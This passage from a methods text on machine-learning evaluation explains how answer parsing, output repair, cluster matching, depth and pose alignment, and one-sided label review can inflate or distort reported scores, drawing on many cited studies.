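| The best of five complete runs, chosen with the labels | 59.6% |
| Any right attempt, chosen with the labels for each question | 76.9% |

The last row is the any-of-k score, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is right. On the 40 uncertain questions, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. That adds about 37 right answers to the 40 certain ones. The first three rows are submitted-answer scores, which count only the one answer picked by a rule that doesn't use the label.

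A user could follow the rule of taking the most common answer, but its value depends on whether the wrong attempts agree with each other. If they all agree, they usually outvote the right ones, and the result is worse than a single attempt. The any-of-five score is 76.9% whether or not they agree, so a user can't tell from it which case applies. The 59.6% for the best complete run comes from the formula for the highest of several scores, using a standard deviation of about 3.1 points for a run's score and an e₅ of 1.16. The outputs and labels are the same as in the last row, but the evaluator makes one choice instead of 100.

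Random guessing on four-option questions would get an any-of-five score of 76.3%, almost the same as the system in the example, but a submitted-answer score of only 25%.

Any-of-k is the right measure when users can check answers easily and reliably, as with a proof checker, because they will then choose a correct answer whenever the attempts include one. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that receives signals from the test's own grader while it chooses, because users may have no such grader. Developers can also use any-of-k to decide what to improve. In the example, choosing perfectly would raise the score from 56% to about 77%, but only better attempts would solve the remaining 20 questions.

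Any-of-k also suits questions about what a system can do at all. If a tester wants to know whether a model can ever produce working attack code, one success in 20 attempts is an important finding. But a customer who will receive one answer and cannot check it needs the submitted-answer score.

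## Fixing format and extracting answers

To compute an any-of-k score or a submitted-answer score, the harness has to identify the answer the system gave in each attempt. With language models, it has to extract that answer from free text. "The answer is 460", "she earns $460 in total" and "460 dollars" mean the same thing, but a program that searches for the words "Final answer:" won't match any of them. Such programs usually rely on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the shape of the text to find, such as a number after a fixed phrase. If the pattern doesn't match, the output is unparseable, and the harness will usually count it as wrong even if a person could see the right answer in it.

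### How much the parser can change a score

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on 15 sets of questions and told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the answer. On open-ended maths problems, the pattern-based parser failed to parse more than 60% of the responses from Llama-3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B. The researchers also had a language model compare each full response with the label. Llama-3 70B's maths score was 30.4 points lower with the pattern-based method than with the language model, and parsing failures accounted for 29.0 of those points. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost less than one point to parsing failures on the same problems.

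A low parsing failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate score. On questions about a given passage, the parser could read almost every response from Gemma-3 27B, but the model's score was still 28.7 points too low. The harness extracted the answers but failed to match them with the labels, often because the answers were too wordy.

Researchers have known about the problem for some time. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared two ways of extracting answers to GSM8K problems. One was a fixed pattern, a number after "The final answer is", and the other was a language model that they prompted to find the final answer. These are the results for four of their six models:

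| Model | Score with the fixed pattern | Score with the model-based parser |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 46.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.5% | 86.0% |

With the fixed pattern, LLaMA appears to be better at maths than GPT-3.5 and Gemini. With the model-based parser, it is well behind both.

Format requirements can also make the answers themselves worse, which a better parser cannot fix. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, LLaMA scored roughly 40 points lower in JSON than in plain text, although only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unparseable. When Tam and colleagues used a setting that forces valid JSON, GPT-3.5 always put its answer before its reasoning on this task, so it could not use that reasoning to reach the answer.

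### A repair that never reads the label

Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, describe a small model trained to classify threats in security logs. The original parser looked for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore. The parser therefore discarded all 50 threat predictions, and the model scored 0%. With a more tolerant parser, the same 50 outputs scored 76%. The model also rated each threat's severity in a field that both parsers could find, and it scored 58% on severity with either parser. The tolerant parser also sorts detailed attack names into broad categories, so accepting the different field name may not account for the whole 76-point gain.

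Suppose that a model like this one writes a sentence of explanation, then the object `{"Threat Type": "SQL injection - union"}`, then an offer of further help. A label-blind repair could work as follows:

1. Save the raw output.
2. Remove any code-block markers and try to parse the rest as JSON. This fails because of the surrounding sentences.
3. Try again with only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. This works.
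4. Rename the field using a fixed list of spellings, so that "Threat Type" becomes `threat_type`.
5. Look up the value in a fixed table, which lists "SQL injection - union" under SQL injection.
6. If no step produces an object, or the table has no entry for the value, record the output as unparseable and score it as wrong.

The second and third steps come from *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), and the renaming and the table follow Garware and Zisad. The table contains every category, but the procedure does not depend on which one is right for this log entry.

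The last step matters because the obvious alternatives give models credit for failed outputs. One alternative is to leave unparseable outputs out of the average. In one test that Berriche and colleagues audited, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs were parseable, and both were correct. Its accuracy is 100% over the parseable outputs but 0.2% over all outputs.

Another repair is to replace a broken output with an empty one. *GutenOCR* (Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model must list every place where a phrase occurs on a scanned page. If the phrase isn't there, the correct output is an empty list. A harness that turned every broken output into an empty list would mark garbled outputs correct on those pages, so the repair is a bad one even though it is label-blind.

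Some evaluators repair much less. Nanyonga and colleagues had a small model extract causes and effects from 300 aviation accident reports and allowed it only two relations, CONTRIBUTES_TO and RESULTS_IN. The model wrote RESULT_IN, without the S, 349 times. The researchers counted every instance as an error because their policy forbade mapping an unsupported label to the nearest permitted one.

A fixed rule that added the missing S would have been label-blind. But the model also wrote RESULT_FROM 120 times and RESULT_OF 68 times, and changing these to the permitted label with the closest spelling, RESULTS_IN, would swap cause and effect. The strict policy probably lowered the model's score only slightly. Only 82 of its 1,068 well-formed relations were correct, and at that rate, fixing the 349 misspelled ones would have added about 27 correct relations out of the 1,868 to be found.

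A model-based parser can handle wordings that no list covers. It is label-blind if it receives the response and the permitted values but not the item's label. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) tested parsers of this kind against human annotation and found them 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task.

A capable parser might finish an incomplete calculation or correct a slip, and the score would then partly reflect the parser's ability. An audit should therefore check whether the extracted answer is faithful to the response, not whether it is correct. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports such an audit of 100 extractions. GPT-4o flagged five as possibly unfaithful, and a human reviewer found one clear error and one ambiguous case among them. In the clear error, the model had changed its answer partway through the response, and the parser extracted the earlier one.

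### When the parser looks for the right answer

The same step becomes label-aware if the parser searches the response for the label, accepts any of several candidate answers that matches it, or tries one repair after another until the result scores. Consider this response to a question with four options:

"Option B fits the first condition, so the answer is B. The second condition seems to point to C."

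The table shows how different rules would score it for each possible label:

| Rule | Label A | Label B | Label C | Label D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require the words "Final answer:" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Take the letter after "the answer is" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Take the last option letter | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Search for the label, or try each rule until one scores | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

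People can reasonably disagree about which of the first three rules is best, but each allows the model at most one answer, while the last gives it two chances. Under the last rule, a program that names two options at random would score 50%, and one that lists all four would score 100%.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses name two options, and that one of the two is correct in 160 of them. If a fixed rule picks the correct option in half of those 160, it marks 80 responses correct. A parser that uses the answer key to choose between the options marks all 160 correct, which inflates the overall score by 8 percentage points.

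A parser can try several patterns if their order is fixed. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a parser that looks for a number after four hash signs, then in a LaTeX box, then after "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the response. This leaves fewer than 0.1% of outputs unparseable. The parser should stop at the first pattern that occurs in the response. The code may differ by only one line, but a parser that stops at the first pattern whose number equals the label is an oracle, because it uses the label to choose which number to grade.

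The choice of a fixed rule can still matter a lot. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports that 55 of the 957 debates the stricter parser could classify changed category when it no longer fell back on the last valid letter. Berriche and colleagues found a much larger effect in a test where models describe a software flaw's severity in a standard code. Models are told to put the code on the final line, but the published parser takes the last code anywhere in the response. The two rules give different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them finds a code.

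A language model judge that sees both the whole response and the label, like the one Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used, extracts and scores the answer in one step. It is allowed to see the label because it is a scorer, but it might accept the response about B and C because the right letter appears in it. To prevent this, an evaluator can have one component extract the answer without seeing the label and another compare the answer with the label, or tell the judge to reject responses that don't settle on an answer.

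*PEARL* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) also repairs outputs until they pass, but it uses a judge instead of an answer key. The system turns scientific papers into graphs of linked claims. It first fixes syntax and label names, logging every change and adding no missing claims. An automatic judge then evaluates the graph, and the system repairs the parts the judge rejects. The repaired graph passes if it gets full marks in a new evaluation of the same kind. None of the 350 graphs passed before these repairs, and 300 did afterwards.

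This loop is a legitimate product feature, because a user with the same judge could run it too. But the judge's score is no longer an independent measure of quality, because the system has corrected its work to suit that judge. The judge's average score for the reasoning links rose from 0.339 to 0.906. A separate program, which checks whether the cited sentences support the claims, found support for 58.4% of claims before the repairs and 55.7% afterwards. This program measures something different from the judge, and Su and colleagues caution that the graphs contain different claims at each stage, but its results do not show a comparable improvement.

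### Better formatting can look like better reasoning

Even a parser that never reads a label can mislead people about why a score changed. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues examined this in self-correction. They divide the change in accuracy after revision into three parts:

change in accuracy = content + recovered format + lost format.

- **Content** covers the items where both answers are parseable. It is the number that went from wrong to right, minus the number that went from right to wrong, as a share of all items.
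- **Recovered format** is the share of items where the first answer was unparseable and the revised one is right.
- **Lost format** is the share where the first answer was right and the revised one is unparseable, with a minus sign.

If both answers are unparseable, the item counts as wrong both times and changes nothing. Every item falls into exactly one group, so the three parts add up to the total.

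Chen and colleagues applied this to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Four of the results are below, in percentage points. MMLU has four-option exam questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions with short answers.

| Model and task | Total change | Content | Recovered format | Lost format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
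| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU, prompt inviting a longer review | −1.0 | 0 | +4.0 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

Almost all of the gain in the first row comes from questions where the parser couldn't read the first answer, so little of it is self-correction. In the second row, the overall score rose by 8 points after revision, but it fell on questions where both answers were readable. TriviaQA is an exception, with a small gain that does come from changed answers. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unparseable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points.

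Format can even determine whether revision appears to help or harm. An earlier set of prompts often made the 2B model run out of space before stating its answer, and with those prompts revision lowered its MMLU score by 5.3 points. With better prompts, revision raised the score by 8.0 points. The combined format effect went from −5.7 to +10.3.

When an unparseable answer becomes parseable, the answer itself may also have changed, so some of what these figures attribute to recovered format could be better reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the models' original responses and extracting the answers again. For multiple-choice questions, they added "Final answer (a single letter):" to each response and allowed the model to produce only one of the option letters. For GSM8K, they allowed only numbers. This made every answer parseable, so if formatting fully explained the format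 part, the total change should have shrunk to the content part.

It shrank most of the way. For the 9B model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, while the content part was 0.8, so re-extraction closed about 67% of the gap. The median was 71% across the combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unparseable. (The paper counts eight of these, but only six meet that cut-off, and the 71% fits those six, which range from 55% to 85%.)

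The remaining gain of about 5 points is hard to interpret. It could be real improvement on questions where the first answer was unreadable, or an effect of the added words, which give the model another chance to answer. The content part isn't a clean measure of reasoning either, because it covers only the items where both answers could be parsed. Chen and colleagues also checked two much larger models and found a content effect of exactly zero in all five tests, even where accuracy rose by 27.5 points. But the parser couldn't read 22% to 49% of those models' first answers, so the tests provide little evidence about those questions.

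The same confusion can arise without any self-correction. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told models to answer in a clipped style that drops small words. Gemma-4-E4B seemed to gain 35.3 points on science and maths questions, but the share of parseable responses also rose, from 49% to 88%. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore report a gain as real only if at least 95% of the model's ordinary responses were parseable.

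### Repair rules written after reading the errors

Labels can also influence a repair through the person who writes it. A programmer runs the evaluation, reads the answers marked wrong, notices some that look right, and adds a rule so that they are marked correct. The finished rule doesn't use any labels, so it passes the change-the-label test. But with different labels, the programmer would have seen different answers marked wrong and might have written different rules.

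This usually inflates the score much less than a label-seeking parser does. Suppose the "first letter" and "last letter" rules are equally good on the 160 responses above that name two options, one of them right. Each rule gets about 80 right, varying by chance. A programmer who tries both and keeps the one that scores higher will get about 85 on average, which raises the score on the whole test by half a point instead of 8. However, a rule narrow enough to fit a single response can amount to writing in the correct answer by hand.

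Some parsing rules leave more room than others for choices that raise the score. Garware and Zisad's parser accepts the spellings of field names that they observed in the model's output, and they report its score on those same outputs. This seems fairly safe, because finding a field doesn't reveal which category is correct. Sorting attack names into categories involves more judgement. Their parser counts "SQL Injection -- OS Command via SQLi" as SQL injection, but command injection is also one of the categories. Nothing suggests that they chose the category that scored better, but somebody who had seen the labels could.

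Reading only the errors also misses wrong answers that the parser has turned into right ones. Chen and colleagues found that their early multiple-choice parser sometimes took any stray letter in an unfinished response as the answer. When they prompted the model to complete some of these responses, its answer matched the extracted letter only 28% to 43% of the time. If the stray letter happened to be correct, the item would never have appeared in a list of errors. They also extended another parser after inspecting its failures, so they describe the results as exploratory.

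As with checkpoints, the remedy is to use one set of items for writing the rules and another for the reported score. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, did this for a different kind of rule-based program, which detects information lost when software converts requests between AI providers' formats. They kept the cases that had shaped their rules apart from batches of cases that language models wrote later without seeing the program. The program found 95 of 125 planted faults in the first six of these batches and 65 of 95 in the next four. These results are a better measure of how it performs on new faults than any result on the cases that shaped the rules.

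For an answer parser, fresh items are new responses, preferably including some from models whose output patterns the programmer hasn't studied. The harness should also save the repaired outputs before anything reads the new labels.

### Reporting the raw and the repaired score

The main objection to strict parsing is that a model can solve a hard equation and still be marked wrong for a trivial slip, such as a missing bracket. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that following a format is a useful ability, but that it shouldn't distort measurements of other abilities, such as mathematical reasoning.

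That is a good reason to repair outputs, but not to hide how many needed it. If other software has to read the answer, a missing bracket can make it useless. An evaluator can report the score without repair, the score with label-blind repair, and the share of outputs that were unparseable before and after repair. Garware and Zisad's model scores 0% without repair and 76% with it. Either score alone would be misleading, but together they indicate that the model can recognise many threats and that its output doesn't work with the original parser.

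As with retry loops, a repair belongs in the tested system if it ships with the product. If the company sells the log classifier with the tolerant parser, 76% is the relevant figure. If customers' own software looks for THREAT_TYPE, they will get nothing from the model, however well it does in the evaluation. Tam and colleagues improved some scores by asking a second model to reformat broken outputs. An evaluator can also include that step if the product will make the extra call, with its added cost and delay.

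Using the same parser for every model doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, because a rule that suits one model may not suit another. Chen and colleagues reran a published self-correction method in which the final answer must appear between pairs of hash signs. The Qwen models also use hash signs for headings, so the parser sometimes failed to find the answer. On GSM8K, the 9B model's score fell by 1.3 points after the full procedure, although the part of the change due to content was slightly positive. The share of each model's answers that can't be parsed shows where the parser may be responsible for a difference in scores.

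## Adjusting outputs or references to match before scoring

An answer parser doesn't need the label, but some outputs must be aligned with the labels before the two can be compared. If a program sorts photos of dogs and cats into two unnamed groups, the evaluator has to decide which group to count as "dog". A model that estimates distances from a single photo may get the proportions of a scene right but not its size. In such cases, evaluators commonly use the labels to find the names, scale or position that make the output fit best, then measure the remaining error.

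This is label-aware repair, but a blanket ban would make some useful systems impossible to score. As with point adjustment, one can also treat the adjustment as part of the scorer, which may read labels. It is more useful to ask what the adjustment removes. An alignment is acceptable if:

- it removes only differences that the task never asked the system to get right,
- it is part of the metric's definition, so readers know what the score leaves out, and
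- the evaluator applies it equally to a no-skill baseline.

### Matching clusters to classes

Clustering accuracy is the highest accuracy that any one-to-one pairing of clusters with classes can give:

accuracy = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σ [π(cᵢ) = yᵢ].

Here cᵢ is the cluster of item i, and the square brackets equal 1 if the paired class is right and 0 if not. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) gives the example of four items from classes 1, 1, 2 and 2, which a model puts in clusters 2, 2, 1 and 1. Matching raises the model's score from 0% to 100%, which is fair because the model grouped the items perfectly and nobody had told it which number to use for which group.

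Taking the maximum also helps a program that guesses. Suppose it assigns each of the four items to a cluster by tossing a coin. There are 16 equally likely outcomes:

| Items whose cluster number equals their class number | Outcomes | Accuracy without matching | Accuracy after best matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
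| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all 16 | | 50% | 68.75% |

The no-skill score is therefore 68.75%, not 50%. With two equal classes and n items, the excess over 50% is roughly 40/√n percentage points, so it falls to about 4 points with 100 items and just over 1 with 1,000. The excess can stay large when there are many classes with only a few items each.

The adjusted Rand index avoids matching. It measures how much two groupings agree and rescales the result so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But the evaluator has to choose what counts as chance. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes a clustering method that, on gene data, beat one kind of random grouping and lost to another. Generating and scoring random groupings with the same number of clusters as the system's output makes the comparison easier to understand.

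Scores also depend on how many times the evaluator matches clusters to classes. Suppose a dataset has 50 dogs and 50 cats, with 40 of each in cluster 1 and 10 of each in cluster 2. The clusters contain no information about species, and a single matching gives 50% accuracy. But if the evaluator first uses the labels to separate the dogs from the cats and then matches each set separately, cluster 1 counts as "dog" for the dogs and "cat" for the cats, and both sets score 80%. *Generalized Category Discovery* found this procedure in public code from earlier research and called its results "overly optimistic". *PACO* (2026) still reports scores from separate matchings, but uses a single matching for its main results.

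Even a single matching goes too far if some of the names aren't arbitrary. In generalized category discovery, a model learns some categories from labelled examples and has to discover others by itself. Many recent models have a fixed output for each category they were taught, so if one of them gives a new species the name of a known one, it has made a mistake. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, show that the standard evaluation can hide such mistakes because it rematches every output. In their example, the model handles a known category and a new one like this:

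| | Items really in the known category | Items really in the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output for the known category | 7 | 46 |
| Model's output for the new category | 44 | 5 |

Only 12 of the 102 items are in the right place, but after the matching step swaps the two names, 90 count as correct.

On Herbarium 19, a set of plant images with 683 categories, this overstated accuracy on the new categories by 17 to 26 points for all seven models tested. When Wang and colleagues kept the known names fixed and matched only the new ones, a version of SimGCD built on the image model CLIP dropped the most, from 38.3% to 12.6%, and fell from second place to last. Another model, ProtoGCD, rose from sixth place to first. On CIFAR-10, with its ten broad categories, the two scoring methods gave identical results. The problem therefore seems to depend on how often a model confuses known categories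 with new ones, which is more likely when the categories look alike.

### Rescaling depth

Models that learn depth from a single camera's video often have no way to learn absolute distances. Evaluators usually multiply all the predicted distances in an image by

median of the true distances / median of the predicted distances.

Suppose a wall, a car and a house are 10, 20 and 40 metres away, and the model predicts 5, 10 and 20. The evaluator doubles every prediction and finds no error. In the next frame nothing has moved, but the model predicts 20, 40 and 80. The evaluator halves these and again finds no error. For a robot using the raw predictions, the car would appear to jump from 10 metres away to 40.

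*Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) therefore uses one factor for the whole test set, the median of the per-image factors. In this example that is 1.25, which puts the car at 12.5 metres in one frame and 50 in the next, so the instability counts as error. The single factor still comes from the true depths, as the paper acknowledges. *Calibrating Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) likens scaling each image separately to calibrating the model against a second sensor, which is unrealistic for a system that has only a camera. According to *Full Surround Monodepth from Multiple Cameras* (2021), scaling each image separately also hides disagreements between cameras on the same car. That paper reports results with and without it.

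Whether rescaling is acceptable depends on how the depth estimates will be used. Blurring the background of a portrait requires only a rough idea of what is near and what is far, but a braking system needs distances in metres. *UniMetric* (2026) presents a method for recovering true scale, and its evaluation corrects only for position and orientation, so errors in scale still count. The review *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) instead fits a scale and a constant shift to every model's output, including models designed to predict absolute distances. This compares all the models equally on the shape of a scene, but the scores no longer measure whether the predicted absolute distances are correct.

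Fitting a shift can also hide distortions of shape. If a model adds 30 metres to every distance, the wall, car and house appear at 40, 50 and 70 metres instead of 10, 20 and 40. The house no longer appears four times as far away as the wall, yet the fit removes the whole error. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) found that metrics computed after such a fit disagree with human judgement, because people notice these distortions. The fit can also lower the scores of good models. *BenchDepth* (2025) reports that a few large errors can skew the fit for a whole image, which favours smooth depth maps over sharp ones.

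A model that predicts one metre everywhere is an obvious no-skill baseline. Median scaling changes its prediction to the true median distance of each image, which may be quite accurate for a flat scene. A depth score after rescaling is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline's score for comparison.

### Aligning a predicted pose

For human bodies and hands, the basic measure is the average distance between each predicted joint and its true position. Procrustes alignment first moves, turns and resizes the whole predicted skeleton to fit the true one. In the definition given by *CAST* (2026), the evaluator finds, for each frame, the scale a, rotation R and shift b that minimise

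Σⱼ ‖aRxⱼ + b − yⱼ‖²,

where xⱼ is the predicted position of joint j and yⱼ the true one. The error is the average distance that remains.

Aligning a predicted hand to the reference before scoring is reasonable for measuring whether the hand is making a fist, which doesn't depend on its angle, but not for measuring whether a robot could take a cup from it. *CodeHOI* (2026), which reconstructs hands handling objects, reports the error with and without alignment. For one model working with rigid objects, alignment reduced the error from 29.1 to 13.1, so more than half of it came from the hand's overall placement and size rather than the pose of its fingers.

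In *Limitations of (Procrustes) Alignment in Assessing Multi-Person Human Pose and Shape Estimation*, Martin and Perrault (2024) object to using the method for video surveillance, where people's positions matter. In their examples, the predicted bodies look right from the camera's viewpoint, but a side view shows them leaning over instead of standing on the ground. Alignment would turn each body upright before the error is measured. They offer pictures rather than measurements, but the pictures are enough to show that the metric can miss this kind of error.

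*The Surprising Effectiveness of Video Diffusion Models for Hand Motion Reconstruction* (2026) considers a no-skill baseline that ignores the video and always predicts a hand in a fixed resting pose. Its average error, measured from the wrist, is about 132 mm, but after Procrustes alignment it would be only 10 to 25 mm. The paper's own model has an aligned error of 9.8 mm on the same dataset, including a penalty for the few hands it misses. An aligned error of 15 mm may therefore reflect little more than the similarity between hands. For this reason, the paper assigns the full, unaligned error to every hand that a model fails to detect.

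### Telling the predictor how many labels to choose

Cluster names, and sometimes scale or position, can be irrelevant to a task, but the number of correct answers matters if the system has to find all of them.

*On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear violation in research on graphs, such as networks of bloggers or proteins. Each node can have several labels, for example a blogger's interests. A classifier scores every possible label, and the number of top-scoring labels to predict then has to be chosen. In hundreds of papers, the evaluator looked up each node's true number of labels and predicted exactly that many.

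To see how much this can help, take one node with one true label and another with five, and a classifier that ranks every true label above every false one. If it predicts three labels for each node, it gets one right on the first node and three on the second. That is four correct labels out of six predicted and six true ones, an F1 of 0.67. If it knows the counts, its F1 is 1. Lin and colleagues prove the general version. Let Kᵢ be the true number of labels for node i and K̂ᵢ the predicted number. Then

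micro-F1 ≤ 2 Σ min(K̂ᵢ, Kᵢ) / Σ (Kᵢ + K̂ᵢ),

where micro-F1 is the F1 computed from all label decisions pooled together. Giving the predictor the true counts raises this ceiling to 1.

They then measured the effect. The table shows micro-F1 for DeepWalk, a popular way of representing nodes as lists of numbers:

| How the number of labels is set | BlogCatalog | PPI |
|---|---|---|
| True number given to the predictor | 0.417 | 0.641 |
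| Score cut-offs tuned on training data | 0.390 | 0.535 |
| Every label that the classifier rates more likely than not | 0.344 | 0.458 |

Using the true counts instead of tuned cut-offs raised micro-F1 by 0.027 on BlogCatalog and 0.106 on PPI. The true counts reveal more on PPI, where nodes have 38 labels on average, than on BlogCatalog, where most bloggers have only one. The cut-offs were tuned to maximise macro-F1 instead, which averages the F1 of each label. On that measure they almost equalled the true counts, with 0.482 against 0.483 on PPI. Cut-offs tuned for micro-F1 might therefore have narrowed the gap.

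The ranking of the three representation methods that Lin and colleagues compared stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. On PPI, DeepWalk's lead over Node2vec was 0.015 with the true counts and 0.053 with tuned cut-offs.

The practice goes back at least to 2009. Several papers justified it on the grounds that choosing cut-offs is difficult and can greatly affect the results, but a user faces the same difficulty. The practice probably also spread because it is harmless when every item has exactly one label, since the number of labels is then already known. Researchers who want to exclude cut-offs from the comparison can score the ranking itself, for instance by the share of each node's five top-ranked labels that are correct.

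### Widening the accepted answers

An evaluator can also change the reference instead of the output. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Asked which airline a plane belongs to, one model answered "Air France". The label was "Airfrance", so the official scorer marked the answer wrong.

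Ye and colleagues wrote fixed rules to repair such mismatches and applied them to about 167,000 answers from four models:

| What the rules change | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | +0.26 points | 31 |
| The accepted references | +1.06 points | 0 |
| Both | +1.34 points | 4 |

Much of the problem was thus in the narrow list of accepted answers, which no amount of output parsing can fix.

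Widening the reference, w(x, y), is fair only if it doesn't depend on the model's output, just as repairing the output, r(x, o), is fair only if it doesn't depend on the label. For example, a rule that accepts "Air France" wherever the label is "Airfrance" can be written before any model has answered. Adding a model's answer to the accepted answers because it looks close enough also fits the reference to the output.

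The zero in the table doesn't show that the wider references are correct, because adding accepted answers can never cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The danger is accepting wrong ones. Ye and colleagues also had a language model judge which of the officially rejected answers were acceptable. Their percentages imply that the judge had rejected about a tenth of the answers recovered by changing both outputs and references. Some of those rejections may be the judge's mistakes, but a sample of newly accepted answers still needs checking.

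Another approach changes the output and the reference by the same rule. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, apply this to flood maps, whose labels often omit water hidden by clouds. They divide the predicted and reference maps into blocks and mark a block as flooded if enough of it is under water. For one flood in Italy, this raised a model's measured precision from 0.52 to 0.80. Neither map influences how the other is simplified, so this isn't label-aware repair. On two small examples with corrected labels, the method's precision was within 0.03 of the precision measured against those labels.

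But the task has become easier. In the Italian case, each block was 256 pixels wide and counted as flooded if water covered just 2.5% of it, so the score no longer measures where in the block the water is. A map that marks everything as flooded would also score higher. If water covers 10% of the pixels but reaches the 2.5% threshold in 40% of the blocks, that map's precision rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The result is useful for deciding which districts to evacuate, but much less useful for deciding which streets.

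### Reviewing only the items marked wrong

Labels are sometimes wrong, and correcting them is a good idea. People usually find the wrong labels by reviewing the items a model got "wrong" and checking whether the model was right. Each correction may be justified, but the resulting score is too high because nobody has checked for items where the model was marked correct only because its answer matched a wrong label.

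Suppose a model's answers match the label on 800 of 1,000 items. A careful reviewer checks the 200 mismatches and finds 40 where the model was right. In 24 of the 800 matches, the label is wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer.

| Items reviewed | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 / 1,000 | 80.0% |
| Mismatches only | (800 + 40) / 1,000 | 84.0% |
| Mismatches and matches | (800 + 40 − 24) / 1,000 | 81.6% |

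The original score was 1.6 points too low, and the half-corrected one is 2.4 points too high. Like revising only the wrong answers, reviewing only the mismatches can never lower a score.

A lenient reviewer adds to the bias, especially for weak systems. If the reviewer accepts 5% of wrong answers, a system with 10% wrong answers gains 0.5 percentage points and one with 40% gains 2.

The judge used by Ye and colleagues reviewed only answers that the official scorer had rejected, so it could only raise scores. On ST-VQA, a set of questions about text in photos, it raised the four models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. Little of that increase came from leniency, because human reviewers agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances in a sample. Some of the answers the official scorer accepted may also have been wrong. The models' average official score was about 75% and the average correction was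 9.2 points, so about 12% of the accepted answers would have to be wrong to cancel the correction. That seems unlikely when the scorer requires a close match in wording. The official scores are probably too low, but by somewhat less than 9.2 points. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting such audits next to the official score, not instead of it.

The remedy is a blind review of a sample that includes matches as well as mismatches. In the example above, the evaluator could have all 200 mismatches reviewed, and 200 of the 800 matches chosen at random. If six of the sampled matches (3%) are wrong, that suggests 24 wrong matches among the 800 and an accuracy of 81.6%, give or take nearly 2 points. The reviewer should see one answer at a time, in random order, without knowing whether it came from the model or the label, or whether the two agreed. The evaluator then has to rescore every system against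 the corrected labels, because corrections found by studying one model's errors would otherwise benefit only that model.

*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) did something close to this on a large scale. The task was entity linking, in which a system finds names in a text and links each to the right Wikipedia page. Paid workers checked about 167,000 links from two models and from the labels of eight datasets, and could accept, change or remove each one. They checked the labels as if they came from a third model, and included links on which the models and labels agreed. They often accepted a higher share of the models' links than of the labels. The labels were also incomplete. In ACE2004, one of the datasets, they lacked nearly 65% of the links that workers had accepted from any source, so ordinary scoring would have counted many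 good links as false positives.

The acceptance rates are probably too high because, as Ding and colleagues point out, people tend to accept what they are shown. Usually only one worker checked each link. The comparison between models and labels is more trustworthy, because any leniency should affect both. Workers had to pass a control task, which screens out inattentive workers but doesn't measure how lenient the rest are. Mixing in a few hundred plausible but deliberately wrong links would measure that leniency, and the share that workers accepted would be the no-skill baseline for the review.

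## Answers that reach the system through the test software

Evaluators use labels on purpose when they align a pose or match clusters to classes, but labels can also reach a repair step by accident. If the harness puts the label y anywhere in the input x, or sends back a message based on y after a failed attempt, a repair of the form r(x, o) becomes label-aware without any change to its own code.

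Answers can easily reach the system through the test software because a benchmark usually stores its questions and answers together. In *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguish among what a benchmark stores, what the system gets at the start, what it observes while it works, and what only the evaluator sees. An agent with access to a whole project folder can read a test file that its instructions never mention. In six of the ten published set-ups they examined, Dai, Cai and colleagues couldn't determine whether the system could read such files.

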